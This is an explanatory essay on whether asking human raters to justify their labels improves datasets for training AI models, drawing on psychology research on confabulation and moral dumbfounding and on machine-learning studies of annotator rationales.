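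Rationales don't prevent inconsistent labels. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset, raters labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that supported their decision. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose labels differed from the dataset's on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and considered 335 of them problematic, including some labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. They reviewed only posts where the labels differed, so their count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. It also doesn't show whether the labels would have been better or worse without rationales.

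*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared workers' justifications within one misinformation project. The workers rated how truthful statements were, chose a web page as evidence and justified their ratings. In two of the four batches, ratings closer to the experts' more often came with text copied from the chosen page. The differences were small, and copying may not have caused them, because workers who read the page carefully were probably more likely both to copy from it and to rate the statement accurately.

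For contested posts, the choice of raters may matter more than whether they give reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that majority labels in HateXplain can misrepresent the communities the posts are about. Raters from outside a group may not know that its members use a word among themselves that would be a slur from anyone else. The paper tested three corrections applied after the labels had been collected, and none restored accuracy on the contested posts. If five outsiders misread such a word, requiring rationales will probably produce five "hateful" labels, each with that word marked as evidence.

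## Are the reasons people write the ones that moved them?

A rater may react to the angry tone of a post, choose the label "hateful", and only then look for something to mark as evidence. If she marks a slur, it is a good reason for the label even though it didn't cause her to choose it, and a reader would naturally but wrongly assume that it did.

The same can happen with free text. Suppose a rater gives the pharmacist a 6 because she comes across as curt, then writes that falsifying accounts betrays an employer's trust. The rater's sentence may be a good justification for a 6, but it misstates how she arrived at it. If she believes her explanation, she isn't lying, and psychologists would call it confabulation.

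### Explaining a choice of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

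In another study, students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most of the students who saw the cold version found these features irritating. They insisted that the features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features irritating. A rater could make the same mistake about the curt pharmacist. The pharmacist's manner might make the false entry seem more sinister, and the rater would then report disliking her because of the false entry.

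Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their reactions by considering what would plausibly cause them. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect, so the first students' reports about what had moved them were apparently no better than an outsider's guess.

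On this view, a rater who explains her rating of 5 is giving her theory of why someone would choose a 5. The theory may well be correct. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A rater who gives a pharmacist a 7 for stealing medicine to sell will probably give that as her reason.

The studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because the researchers chose situations where they expected mistakes. Some people may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because it was cited very often but had not led to a continuing programme of experiments. People may also understand their moral judgments better than their choices between stockings,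 because they have had more practice defending moral judgments.

### Principles that people follow but can't state

To find out whether someone's stated principle explains her judgments, researchers first need to know which principle her judgments follow. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this with pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. They tested three principles:

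- Harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act.
- Harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect.
- Harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that saves the five by sending the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man in front of the boxcar. Evan's plan requires the man to be hit, whereas Dennis's does not. In a third, the footbridge version of the trolley problem, Frank pushes the man by hand.

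The researchers analysed ratings from 332 people who volunteered on a website. The average ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed participants pairs they had rated in line with a principle, reminded them which story they had judged more permissible, and asked them to explain the difference. The table shows how the researchers classified 526 explanations. The columns can add up to more than 100% because an explanation could fit several descriptions.

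| Explanation | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts | 10% | 29% | 32% |

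Most people could explain why they judged actions more harshly than omissions, but fewer than a third could explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Dennis. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button, or assumed that a harm would not occur when the story made clear that it would.

People blamed a mistake or added facts when explaining 5% of the judged pairs about actions and omissions, and 9% of each of the other kinds of pair. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people had made up some of these explanations when they couldn't justify their ratings. Genuine misclicks should be about equally common whichever principle the stories test. If 5% is the normal rate of genuine errors, a little under half of the explanations in the 9% groups would be made up.

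People might have worked out the principle about actions and omissions only when they saw the two stories side by side, so the 81% doesn't prove that they had consciously applied it. A quarter of the participants had studied moral philosophy, so ordinary raters might find it harder to state any of the principles.

People who had judged physical contact more harshly often noticed this but would not defend it. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but "that view is hard to justify now". Having to give reasons showed this person an influence that they rejected. But this happened because the researchers had put the two stories side by side, and a rater who sees only one story has no difference to explain.

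A similar pair could involve the pharmacist. In one version, she gives her patient the last box of a medicine, knowing that another customer will spend a day in pain without it. In the other, she keeps the box from that customer because his pain will get the supplier to send an emergency delivery with enough for her patient. Raters might score the second version a point higher without being able to say why. A developer could find the principle about using people as a means by comparing the scores, but would miss it by only counting the principles in the raters' rationales.

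### Keeping a verdict after losing the argument

In a 2000 study, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged anyone who called this wrong, for example by pointing out that nobody was harmed. At first 20% of participants said it was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Some of the others said they couldn't explain their verdict but still knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Stanley et al. (2019) note that researchers have reported similar effects with other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

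Not all of the remaining 68% should be counted as lacking reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that participants tended not to believe the siblings' actions were harmless. If they expected the relationship to suffer, they had a reason to condemn those actions, whatever the interviewer told them. They may have stopped mentioning it because repeating an objection the interviewer has dismissed seems rude or slow-witted. Others may have thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself, in which case "it's just wrong" is a statement of principle.

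When Royzman and colleagues left out everyone who held either of these beliefs, only 4 of 53 participants still seemed dumbfounded. The researchers interviewed those four and pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers. Three then changed their answers, so only one participant still seemed dumbfounded.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied that agreeing with a reason doesn't mean that the reason led to the judgment. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, he says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is another reason not to swim, but he had already decided before his friend mentioned it.

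McHugh and colleagues gave 110 people the story of Julie and Mark, followed by counter-arguments. Twenty were dumbfounded, meaning they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Excluding everyone who agreed with either of Royzman's reasons removed all 20, but it also removed 12 of the 22 people who had said that there was nothing wrong. Those 12 had accepted a reason for condemning the siblings without condemning them. When McHugh and colleagues instead excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it in their own words when first explaining their verdict, 52 people remained, of whom 8 were dumbfounded.

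This is good evidence that agreeing with a reason doesn't reliably show what caused a judgment, but weaker evidence that the eight had no reason. Anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, so "I can't think of a reason" was also the quickest way to keep calling the act wrong. Most participants (62%) said they could give a reason.

The story of Julie and Mark is unusual, but *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also used one much closer to the pharmacist's, in which a man called Heinz steals a drug to save his wife. The participants were 42 people in China, 181 from India and 253 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In each sample, between 11% and 19% said that Heinz had acted wrongly but that they couldn't think of a reason. Of the 132 Indian participants who called the theft wrong, 20 (about 15%) said they couldn't think of a reason, and the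 rest said they had one. The researchers didn't check whether participants believed the details of the story, so Royzman's objection could apply here too.

On a familiar moral question, then, most people can give a reason when they condemn someone. A text box also puts less pressure on them than these studies did, because nobody argues back. But if a labelling platform requires an answer, a rater without a reason has to write something, and the easiest thing to write is whatever sounds plausible. A developer could add the option "I can't say why" and pay the same for it. Some raters would choose it to save time, so the developer would have to watch for those who chose it unusually often.

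### Defending the opposite answer

People who can't find a reason for their own view may still find one for the opposite view if they think it is theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with 160 people in a park in Sweden. Participants rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles, and others concerned current controversies. The researchers then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three answers aloud and explain them.

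Two of the three statements had changed. The originals were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered a new set. If someone had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, that rating was now next to a statement that governments should be permitted to do so.

Participants failed to notice a little over half of the changes, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the participants' original answers. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

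Weak opinions explain only part of this. People were more likely to notice a change if they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31% of the changes to ratings of 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing changes than anyone else.

The experimenters may have made the changes harder to challenge by summing up the participant's supposed view after each statement in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?". Some people may have simply gone along with it. People also have good reason to trust an answer in their own handwriting. But participants could easily have said that they had misread the statement, as many of those who noticed a change did. The experimenters also asked several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

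The result fits the theory that people reach moral verdicts by intuition and find arguments later. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes other evidence that people reason towards a moral conclusion they already favour, even when they have nothing to gain from it. But Hall and colleagues point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. The participants' arguments may have done more to shape their views than the theory allows.

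The result means that a rater's willingness to defend a score doesn't show that she chose it. Suppose a software error reverses the scale, so that a rater's 2 for the pharmacist becomes a 6. If a developer shows her the 6 a week later and asks for her reasons, she might defend it with a good paragraph about honesty. It would be safer to have her rate the story again before she sees the old score.

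Asking her whether she has changed her mind would not be a reliable check either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one.

### Why a made-up reason can still be useful

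A justification is still worth having even if it doesn't describe what caused the judgment. Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* distinguishes normative reasons, which justify something, from explanatory reasons, which explain it. A mathematician might believe a theorem because of a hunch and find the proof a year later. The proof didn't cause her belief, but other mathematicians can check it, and they would be foolish to accept the theorem on her hunch alone. Likewise, a rater who condemns the pharmacist owes her a justification, even if nobody ever learns which details of the story produced the verdict.

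The problem with this reply is that few moral claims can be proved. A proof of a theorem rules out its opposite, but there can be decent arguments both for giving the pharmacist a 6 and for giving a 2, and the participants in Sweden could argue for either side of an issue. A reviewer therefore learns little from seeing that a rater can argue for her score. He learns more if she explains why the opposing considerations count for less, because that is what a rater who gave a 2 and one who gave a 6 disagree about.

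A rationale can also reveal that the rater is mistaken about the case, whether or not the mistake caused her score. If she writes that the pharmacist kept the money, she has misread the story. If she writes that the owner will be ruined when he finds out, she may have rejected the statement that he will never notice, much as many people refused to believe that Julie and Mark would be unharmed. The developer can then correct her, or rewrite the story to make that statement easier to believe. If several raters write that their answer depends on whether the patient could have waited, the story should probably include that information.

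A reviewer should be more careful about drawing conclusions from what the rationales omit. Even if none of them mentions the pharmacist's manner, it may still have affected every score, just as position affected the choice of stockings. The reviewer could find out only by comparing the scores for the warm and curt versions.

### Reasons written by a language model

Even these limited uses depend on the rater having written the rationale herself. Veselovsky and colleagues were already studying crowd workers' use of language models in 2023, but models have improved so much since then that an estimate from that time would be a poor guide to how many raters use them now. Use probably also varies between projects, since a chatbot helps a rater more with writing a paragraph than with marking a word.

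Requiring a written justification deters careless work less when raters can use a chatbot, which can justify a random answer in seconds. A rater can give the pharmacist a 3 without reading the story, then paste the story and the score into a chatbot and ask for a justification. A long, fluent rationale is no longer evidence that the rater spent any time on the case.

Reviewers also can't use the rationale to check her thinking. Suppose she does read the story but wrongly believes that a colleague made the false entry, and gives the pharmacist a 2. If she wrote the rationale herself, she might say that the pharmacist "only covered for someone else", and a reviewer would spot the mistake. A chatbot given the story and the score will probably describe the facts correctly and argue that the patient's need excuses most of the deceit. Her misreading would still determine the score, but a reviewer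 couldn't detect it from the rationale.

The people in the Swedish park at least made their own arguments for positions they had come to accept as theirs. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's rationale without reading it hasn't even shown that she could defend her score. If she reads it, it may persuade her, and her later scores may then reflect the chatbot's arguments.

Software that tries to recognise machine-written text is risky to rely on, even if it is usually right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written rationales and wrongly flags 5% of those that people wrote. If a share $p$ of all rationales is machine-written, the share of flagged rationales that people actually wrote is

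$$\frac{0.05(1-p)}{0.05(1-p) + 0.9p}$$

When a fifth of the rationales are machine-written, about 18% of the ones the detector flags were written by people. When only a twentieth are machine-written, that share rises to about 51%, so about half of the raters the developer accused would be innocent. A developer therefore can't interpret the detector's results without a rough idea of how many rationales are machine-written.

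Recording whether a rater typed or pasted her text gives another clue, but she can retype a chatbot's answer, and an honest rater may paste from her own notes. Some raters also use a model to translate or correct reasons they thought of themselves. A project could let them write in their own language, or ask them to submit their rough notes with the polished version.

A short, unannounced conversation would be harder to fake. The reviewer could ask the rater what her score would be if the patient had a free supply of the medicine at home, and why. A rater who has thought about the case can usually answer at once, although she may be nervous, or may have forgotten the details if the call comes days later. Conversations are expensive, so a developer could hold them for only a small random sample of scores.

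It may be cheaper to give raters less reason to use a chatbot for their justifications. A developer can pay for the time that writing takes, ask for one plain sentence instead of a paragraph, and tell reviewers to ignore grammar and length. These steps would not stop a rater who wants to do no work at all.

Such a rater may also let the chatbot choose the score. If three of the five raters of the pharmacist's case ask the same chatbot and it gives each of them a 4, the median score will be 4 whatever the other two think. The raters would seem to agree unusually well, but three of the five scores the developer paid for would have come from one chatbot.

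## What do rationales add to datasets and to the models trained on them?

Asking for a rationale can change the label. Crowd workers, for example, judged web pages more accurately when they had to copy a passage. The rationale is also extra data, which a developer can use even if the label stays the same. Suppose a rater would have given the pharmacist a 5 with or without a text box. Her sentence "she lied to someone who trusted her" gives a model or a researcher information that the number doesn't contain, even though it doesn't make the 5 more accurate.

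To measure both effects, a developer could train three models: the first on labels from raters who gave no reasons, the second on labels from raters who gave reasons, with the reasons removed, and the third on those same labels with the reasons included. If the second model performs better than the first, requiring reasons improved the labels, and if the third performs better than the second, the text itself helped. Most of the projects described below collected reasons with every label, so at best they can measure the value of the text.

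### Deleting the evidence from a film review

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The program gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a review, and classed the review as favourable if the total was above zero.

One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted phrases that supported each label, averaging between eight and nine per review. A typical phrase in a favourable review would be "the romance was enchanting". For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. They reasoned that the program should be less sure of the label without some of the evidence.

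Let $x$ stand for the words in a review, $v$ for the words in the copy, $w$ for the weights, and $y$ for the label (1 if favourable, −1 if not). Ordinary training looks for weights that satisfy

$$y\,(w \cdot x) \ge 1$$

for as many reviews as possible. The highlights add a requirement for each copy:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu$$

The words that disappear with the phrase must push the total towards the correct label by at least $\mu$, a margin that the researchers tuned. The program can break either requirement, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

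With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The labels came from the reviewers' own scores for the films and were the same with and without highlights, so the whole gain came from the information in the highlights.

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four people who tested it, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. Highlights could still be a good use of money. If highlighting doubles the time, labeling 800 reviews and highlighting half of them takes as long as labeling 1,200 without highlights. Training on those 800 reviews reached 89.2%, slightly more than training on 1,600 reviews without highlights.

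These four people labelled some reviews with highlighting and others without it, but Zaidan and colleagues give only a combined range for their accuracy, 92% to 97%. With 50 reviews per task, a small effect on the labels would have been hard to detect anyway.

The program also had no prior training in English, so it had to learn from the examples that "enchanting" is praise. A current language model has already learned this, so it may gain much less from highlights. In the cancer-report study mentioned earlier, adding human rationales to the training data brought no consistent benefit.

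Moral highlights pose a further problem because the same words can support opposite labels. This happened even with film reviews, where one annotator highlighted a sentence saying that a film came together despite "its numerous flaws" as evidence of a favourable review, and another highlighted part of it as evidence of an unfavourable one. In the pharmacist's story, a lenient rater might mark "gives medicine to a patient who cannot pay" because it was kind, and a severe one because the medicine wasn't hers to give. A program trained on both highlights would get contradictory evidence about whether these words make the act less wrong or worse.

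### Explanations that give away the answer

Free text avoids that confusion, since raters can say why a detail matters. But many written explanations are uninformative. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined 1,221 explanations that crowd workers wrote for CoS-E, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. About 88% added no background knowledge. One worker's explanation of why someone might want a large house was "This word is most relevant".

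Many explanations also gave away the answer. People who saw the explanation and the answer options but not the question could pick the right option for 43% of the questions. With explanations from ECQA, a more carefully written collection for the same kind of question, they could do so for 78%.

Explanations that leak the answer can seem more useful for training than they are. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model with and without explanations, then tested it both ways. They also used QuaRTz, which pairs questions with general statements that don't reveal the answer, for example that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. The table shows how often the model was right.

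| Explanations in training | Test without explanations | Test with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None (CoS-E) | 57.0% | 46.1% |
| All (CoS-E) | 48.2% | 78.5% |
| None (ECQA) | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| All (ECQA) | 38.1% | 96.6% |
| None (QuaRTz) | 70.9% | 38.3% |
| All (QuaRTz) | 64.7% | 81.5% |

Training with explanations helped a great deal if the model also received an explanation at test time. In CoS-E, much of that help came from explanations that leaked the answer. The model trained with all the explanations was right 96% of the time when the explanation leaked the answer without adding knowledge, but only 58% of the time when it neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge. The QuaRTz result shows that text can also help without leaking the answer.

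When the test included no explanations, however, the models trained with them did worse than the ones trained without them, apparently because they had come to rely on them. This test is more relevant for a developer who wants a model to judge new moral stories, because no rater will have explained those stories. The film review program didn't have this problem because it used the highlights only to set its weights and judged new reviews without any.

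Moral rationales can easily reveal the rating they explain. A 7 on the pharmacist's scale means "extremely wrong", so a model given the rationale "what she did was extremely wrong" can predict the 7 without any information about the pharmacist. Deleting such phrases would help only partly, because "she just wanted to help" still suggests a low score. Sentence order can also reveal the answer. ECQA's writers always explained the right option before rejecting the others, and the score of a model trained on a few of these explanations dropped from 94% to 77% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

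### Training a model to write its own reasons

A developer can avoid leaks at test time by training the model to write its own reason before giving a verdict. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried this at the chip maker NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Paid annotators compared two chatbot answers, rated one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. They couldn't call the answers equally good, although they could reject both.

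The researchers used 6,766 of these comparisons to train reward models, which score chatbot answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one answer is known to be better. A model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 out of 100, while one trained to give only its choice scored 90.0. The original model scored 84.0 without this training.

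In this test, the human-written justifications lowered the overall score slightly. Most of the loss came from mathematics and programming tasks, where the score was 84.9 with justifications and 90.9 without them. Justifications seemed to help on the hardest comparisons of ordinary conversation, where the score was 82.2 with them and 80.0 without. This is mildly encouraging for moral labels, which resemble difficult conversations more than programming, but a 2.2-point difference in one part of one test is weak evidence.

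NVIDIA's best model, which scored 94.1, learned from the ratings and preferences without the written reasons, and gave each answer a number instead of writing about it. But the annotators had also justified those preferences, and if the requirement made them choose more carefully, every model in the comparison benefited. Wang and colleagues had no group of annotators who gave preferences without reasons, so they could measure what the text added but not whether having to write it changed the preferences.

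OpenAI's collective alignment project used justifications to check proposed changes to the rules for its models. Participants explained their rankings, so the data can't show whether explaining changed them. Hitzig and colleagues found that the participants' own criteria predicted preferences better than guessing, but measuring how much the criteria add would require a comparison with a model trained on the same people's rankings alone.

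### What a shared score can hide

Reasons that don't help train a model may still help researchers understand disagreement. Wang and colleagues mostly removed disagreement instead. For each pair of answers, they kept the three most similar ratings and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, or if their average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

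The pharmacist received five ratings: 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The same rule would keep the 5, 6 and 7 and record a 6, though the average of all five is 4.6. It would discard the 2 and the 3 before anyone had read those raters' reasons.

Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose two raters give the pharmacist a 5, one because she deceived her employer and the other because she stole the medicine. The dataset shows two identical scores. Changing the story would separate them, as in these invented scores:

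| Version of the story | Rater who objects to the deceit | Rater who objects to the theft |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the medicine and hides the loss | 5 | 5 |
| She takes the medicine and records it openly | 2 | 5 |
| She pays for the medicine but falsifies the sales record | 5 | 2 |

A model trained only on scores for the first version can't predict that the raters will disagree about the others, but a researcher who read their reasons could. A developer could instead ask both raters to score all three versions. This takes more labels, but it doesn't depend on the raters being right about why they chose a 5.

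Reasons can also show that raters agree more than their scores suggest. If one rater gives a 3 and another a 5, and both write that the patient's need excuses the theft but not the false record, they differ only in how much weight they give the false record, or perhaps only in how they use the scale.

### Putting raters on a common scale

Some raters use the top of a scale freely and others almost never do. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried to correct for this with written explanations. Crowd workers read an article and a question about it, judged whether an answer was complete or missing minor, major or all information, and explained their judgment.

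GPT-4, a language model, then turned each judgment into a score from 0 to 100. It received the label, the explanation, the article, any sentences that the worker had listed as missing, and a scoring guide. The guide's deductions included 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major one. Three experts scored 145 of the same judgments using the same guide. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points. A simple conversion, which gave every "missing minor" answer 70 points and every "missing major" answer 30, differed from it by a mean of 10.1 points.

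Most of that improvement didn't require a separate explanation for each judgment. Wadhwa and colleagues also averaged GPT-4's scores for each label and gave that average to every judgment with the label. The resulting scores were 8.4 points from the experts' scores. The gain came from the "missing minor" answers, which now received about 79 points instead of 70, reducing their average error from 15.1 points to 8.7.

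For answers missing major information, GPT-4 was further from the experts than the simple conversion was (14.4 points against 12.8). The experts also had trouble with these answers, and pairs of them differed by 13 to 22 points on average. Rescaling didn't bring the workers' judgments closer together (their correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 after), which the researchers welcomed because they wanted to keep honest disagreement. Every worker had to write an explanation, so the project couldn't test whether writing one changed the labels.

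The scoring guide would be a bigger problem for moral labels than for missing information, where Wadhwa and colleagues could assume that a right answer existed. If a guide for the pharmacist's case added 30 points for deceiving an employer, it would settle the question that the raters are supposed to answer. A more neutral guide could base scores on how strongly a rater condemns the act, for example whether she would excuse it, criticise it or want it punished. Two raters who both write "I wouldn't have done it, but I don't blame her" could then receive the same score, whatever their moral theory.

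### Asking raters whether they still agree with themselves

When annotators label the same item differently, the cause may be reasonable disagreement or a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations to distinguish the two in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one they chose.

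At least a month later, the raters saw all 1,933 explanations again, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. This standard is useful for moral questions because it doesn't require a gold label. A rater who wrote that the pharmacist kept the money would probably see her mistake on rereading the story. One who wrote that good intentions don't excuse false records would probably stand by it, and so might a colleague who had said the opposite.

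The annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations. But the rejected ones were spread across many pairs, and 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that annotators stood by. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second rise is less impressive than it looks, because removing labels that most other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. Even after this filtering, many pairs had more than one label.

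Annotators sometimes judged their own explanations differently than their colleagues did. One pair concerned whether newspaper inserts could cost as much as $5, given that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator had labeled the pair a contradiction because the text said cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected that explanation, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a higher price, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

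Some annotators may have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, or because they saw that they were in the minority. A developer could ask raters to review their own explanations before showing them anyone else's. The method also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or almost 20 minutes per pair for the four combined. It also can't detect a prejudice that the rater still holds, because someone who writes "she was rude, so I don't trust her motives" may find this just as convincing a month later.

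*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ. It treats the explanations as a record of annotators' reasoning when they chose the label, not as later rationalisation. Writing the explanation while labelling prevents people from forgetting their reasons, but they can still invent some. Neither project had a group that labelled without explaining, so neither shows whether explanations improved the first labels.

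### Datasets about morality

A few datasets attach reasons to moral material. In *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked moral language in 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, using categories from Moral Foundations Theory. The theory groups moral concerns into five pairs, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. For each tweet with moral content, annotators chose up to three categories and highlighted the words that supported each one.

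These labels describe which moral concerns a tweet expresses, not whether anyone acted wrongly. A tweet that said "the pharmacist cheated her boss" would get the cheating label even if the annotator thought the pharmacist had done the right thing. This makes it easier for annotators to agree on the labels than on the pharmacist's score. Two annotators labelled each Portuguese tweet, and after a round of discussion that resolved some misunderstandings, their kappa was above 0.6 for every category. Their highlights matched less closely. Both annotators marked roughly 55% to 63% of the words that either one marked.

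The other three languages, which make up almost two thirds of the tweets, had one annotator each, so nobody can calculate agreement for them. All the annotators highlighted evidence, so the dataset can't show how highlighting affected the labels. The instructions also discouraged them from using the same words for two categories. In the pharmacist's story, "hides the loss in the pharmacy's accounts" could be both cheating and betrayal, and an annotator who followed that advice would have to choose one or split the phrase.

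Trager and colleagues tested existing language models on the tweets instead of training new ones on the highlights. However, they report that highlights in HateXplain, the hate speech dataset described earlier, had improved models' performance and reduced bias. This shows that highlights can help with a partly moral task, though recognising hateful posts doesn't require weighing one duty against another.

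Some moral datasets contain reasons written by language models rather than raters. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used models to write details that make an action more or less acceptable, with an explanation for each. For example, setting a fire is worse in a field of dry grass because the fire is likely to spread. The dataset has about 578,000 explanations, and people who checked a sample of 1,000 considered 98.5% of the sample valid.

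That is far more text than a developer could afford to buy from raters, and it may help teach a model which details matter. But the checkers only confirmed that the explanations were sensible. They didn't say whether the reasons were their own or how much weight they would give them. If a model explained why the patient's need makes the pharmacist's act more acceptable, a rater who gave the pharmacist a 2 and one who gave her a 6 could both call the explanation valid.

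### Whose reasons do models match?

People who choose the same label may still point to different evidence, and these differences can correlate with social group. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked 744 people to label short texts as positive or negative, or to answer common-sense questions, and to mark the words that supported their choice. The participants came in equal numbers from six groups, combining two age ranges with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group labelled each item.

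The researchers then looked only at items on which all six people had chosen the same label, and found that their highlights still differed. White participants' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black participants' highlights were the least similar when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

Jakobsen and colleagues also trained 16 language models on the original labels, without highlights, and estimated which words had most influenced each model's answers. On the texts labelled positive or negative, these words generally matched the highlights of older participants better than those of younger ones. The exception was film reviews, where they matched the highlights of young White participants better than those of older White participants. There were no large differences between groups on the common-sense questions. A model whose answers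 matched a group's labels well didn't necessarily match that group's highlights.

The differences between groups were modest. The match between models and people averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best-matched group typically scored about 0.05 higher than the worst-matched one. Methods for estimating which words influenced a model also often disagree with one another. The models were much smaller than today's, and the tasks weren't moral ones. Everyone marked evidence, so the study doesn't show whether marking it affected the labels.

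Still, the finding matters for anyone who plans to train a model on moral rationales. Suppose pharmacists and patients both give the pharmacist a 5, but the pharmacists highlight the false record and the patients highlight that she took medicine others might need. A developer who looked only at the scores would see no difference between the groups and might buy rationales from whichever was cheaper. A model trained on the pharmacists' highlights would learn to give false records more weight. It might then judge a nurse who alters a chart more harshly than the patients would, even though both groups agreed on the score it learned from. To detect this, the developer would have to record who wrote each rationale and test the model on new stories scored by both groups.
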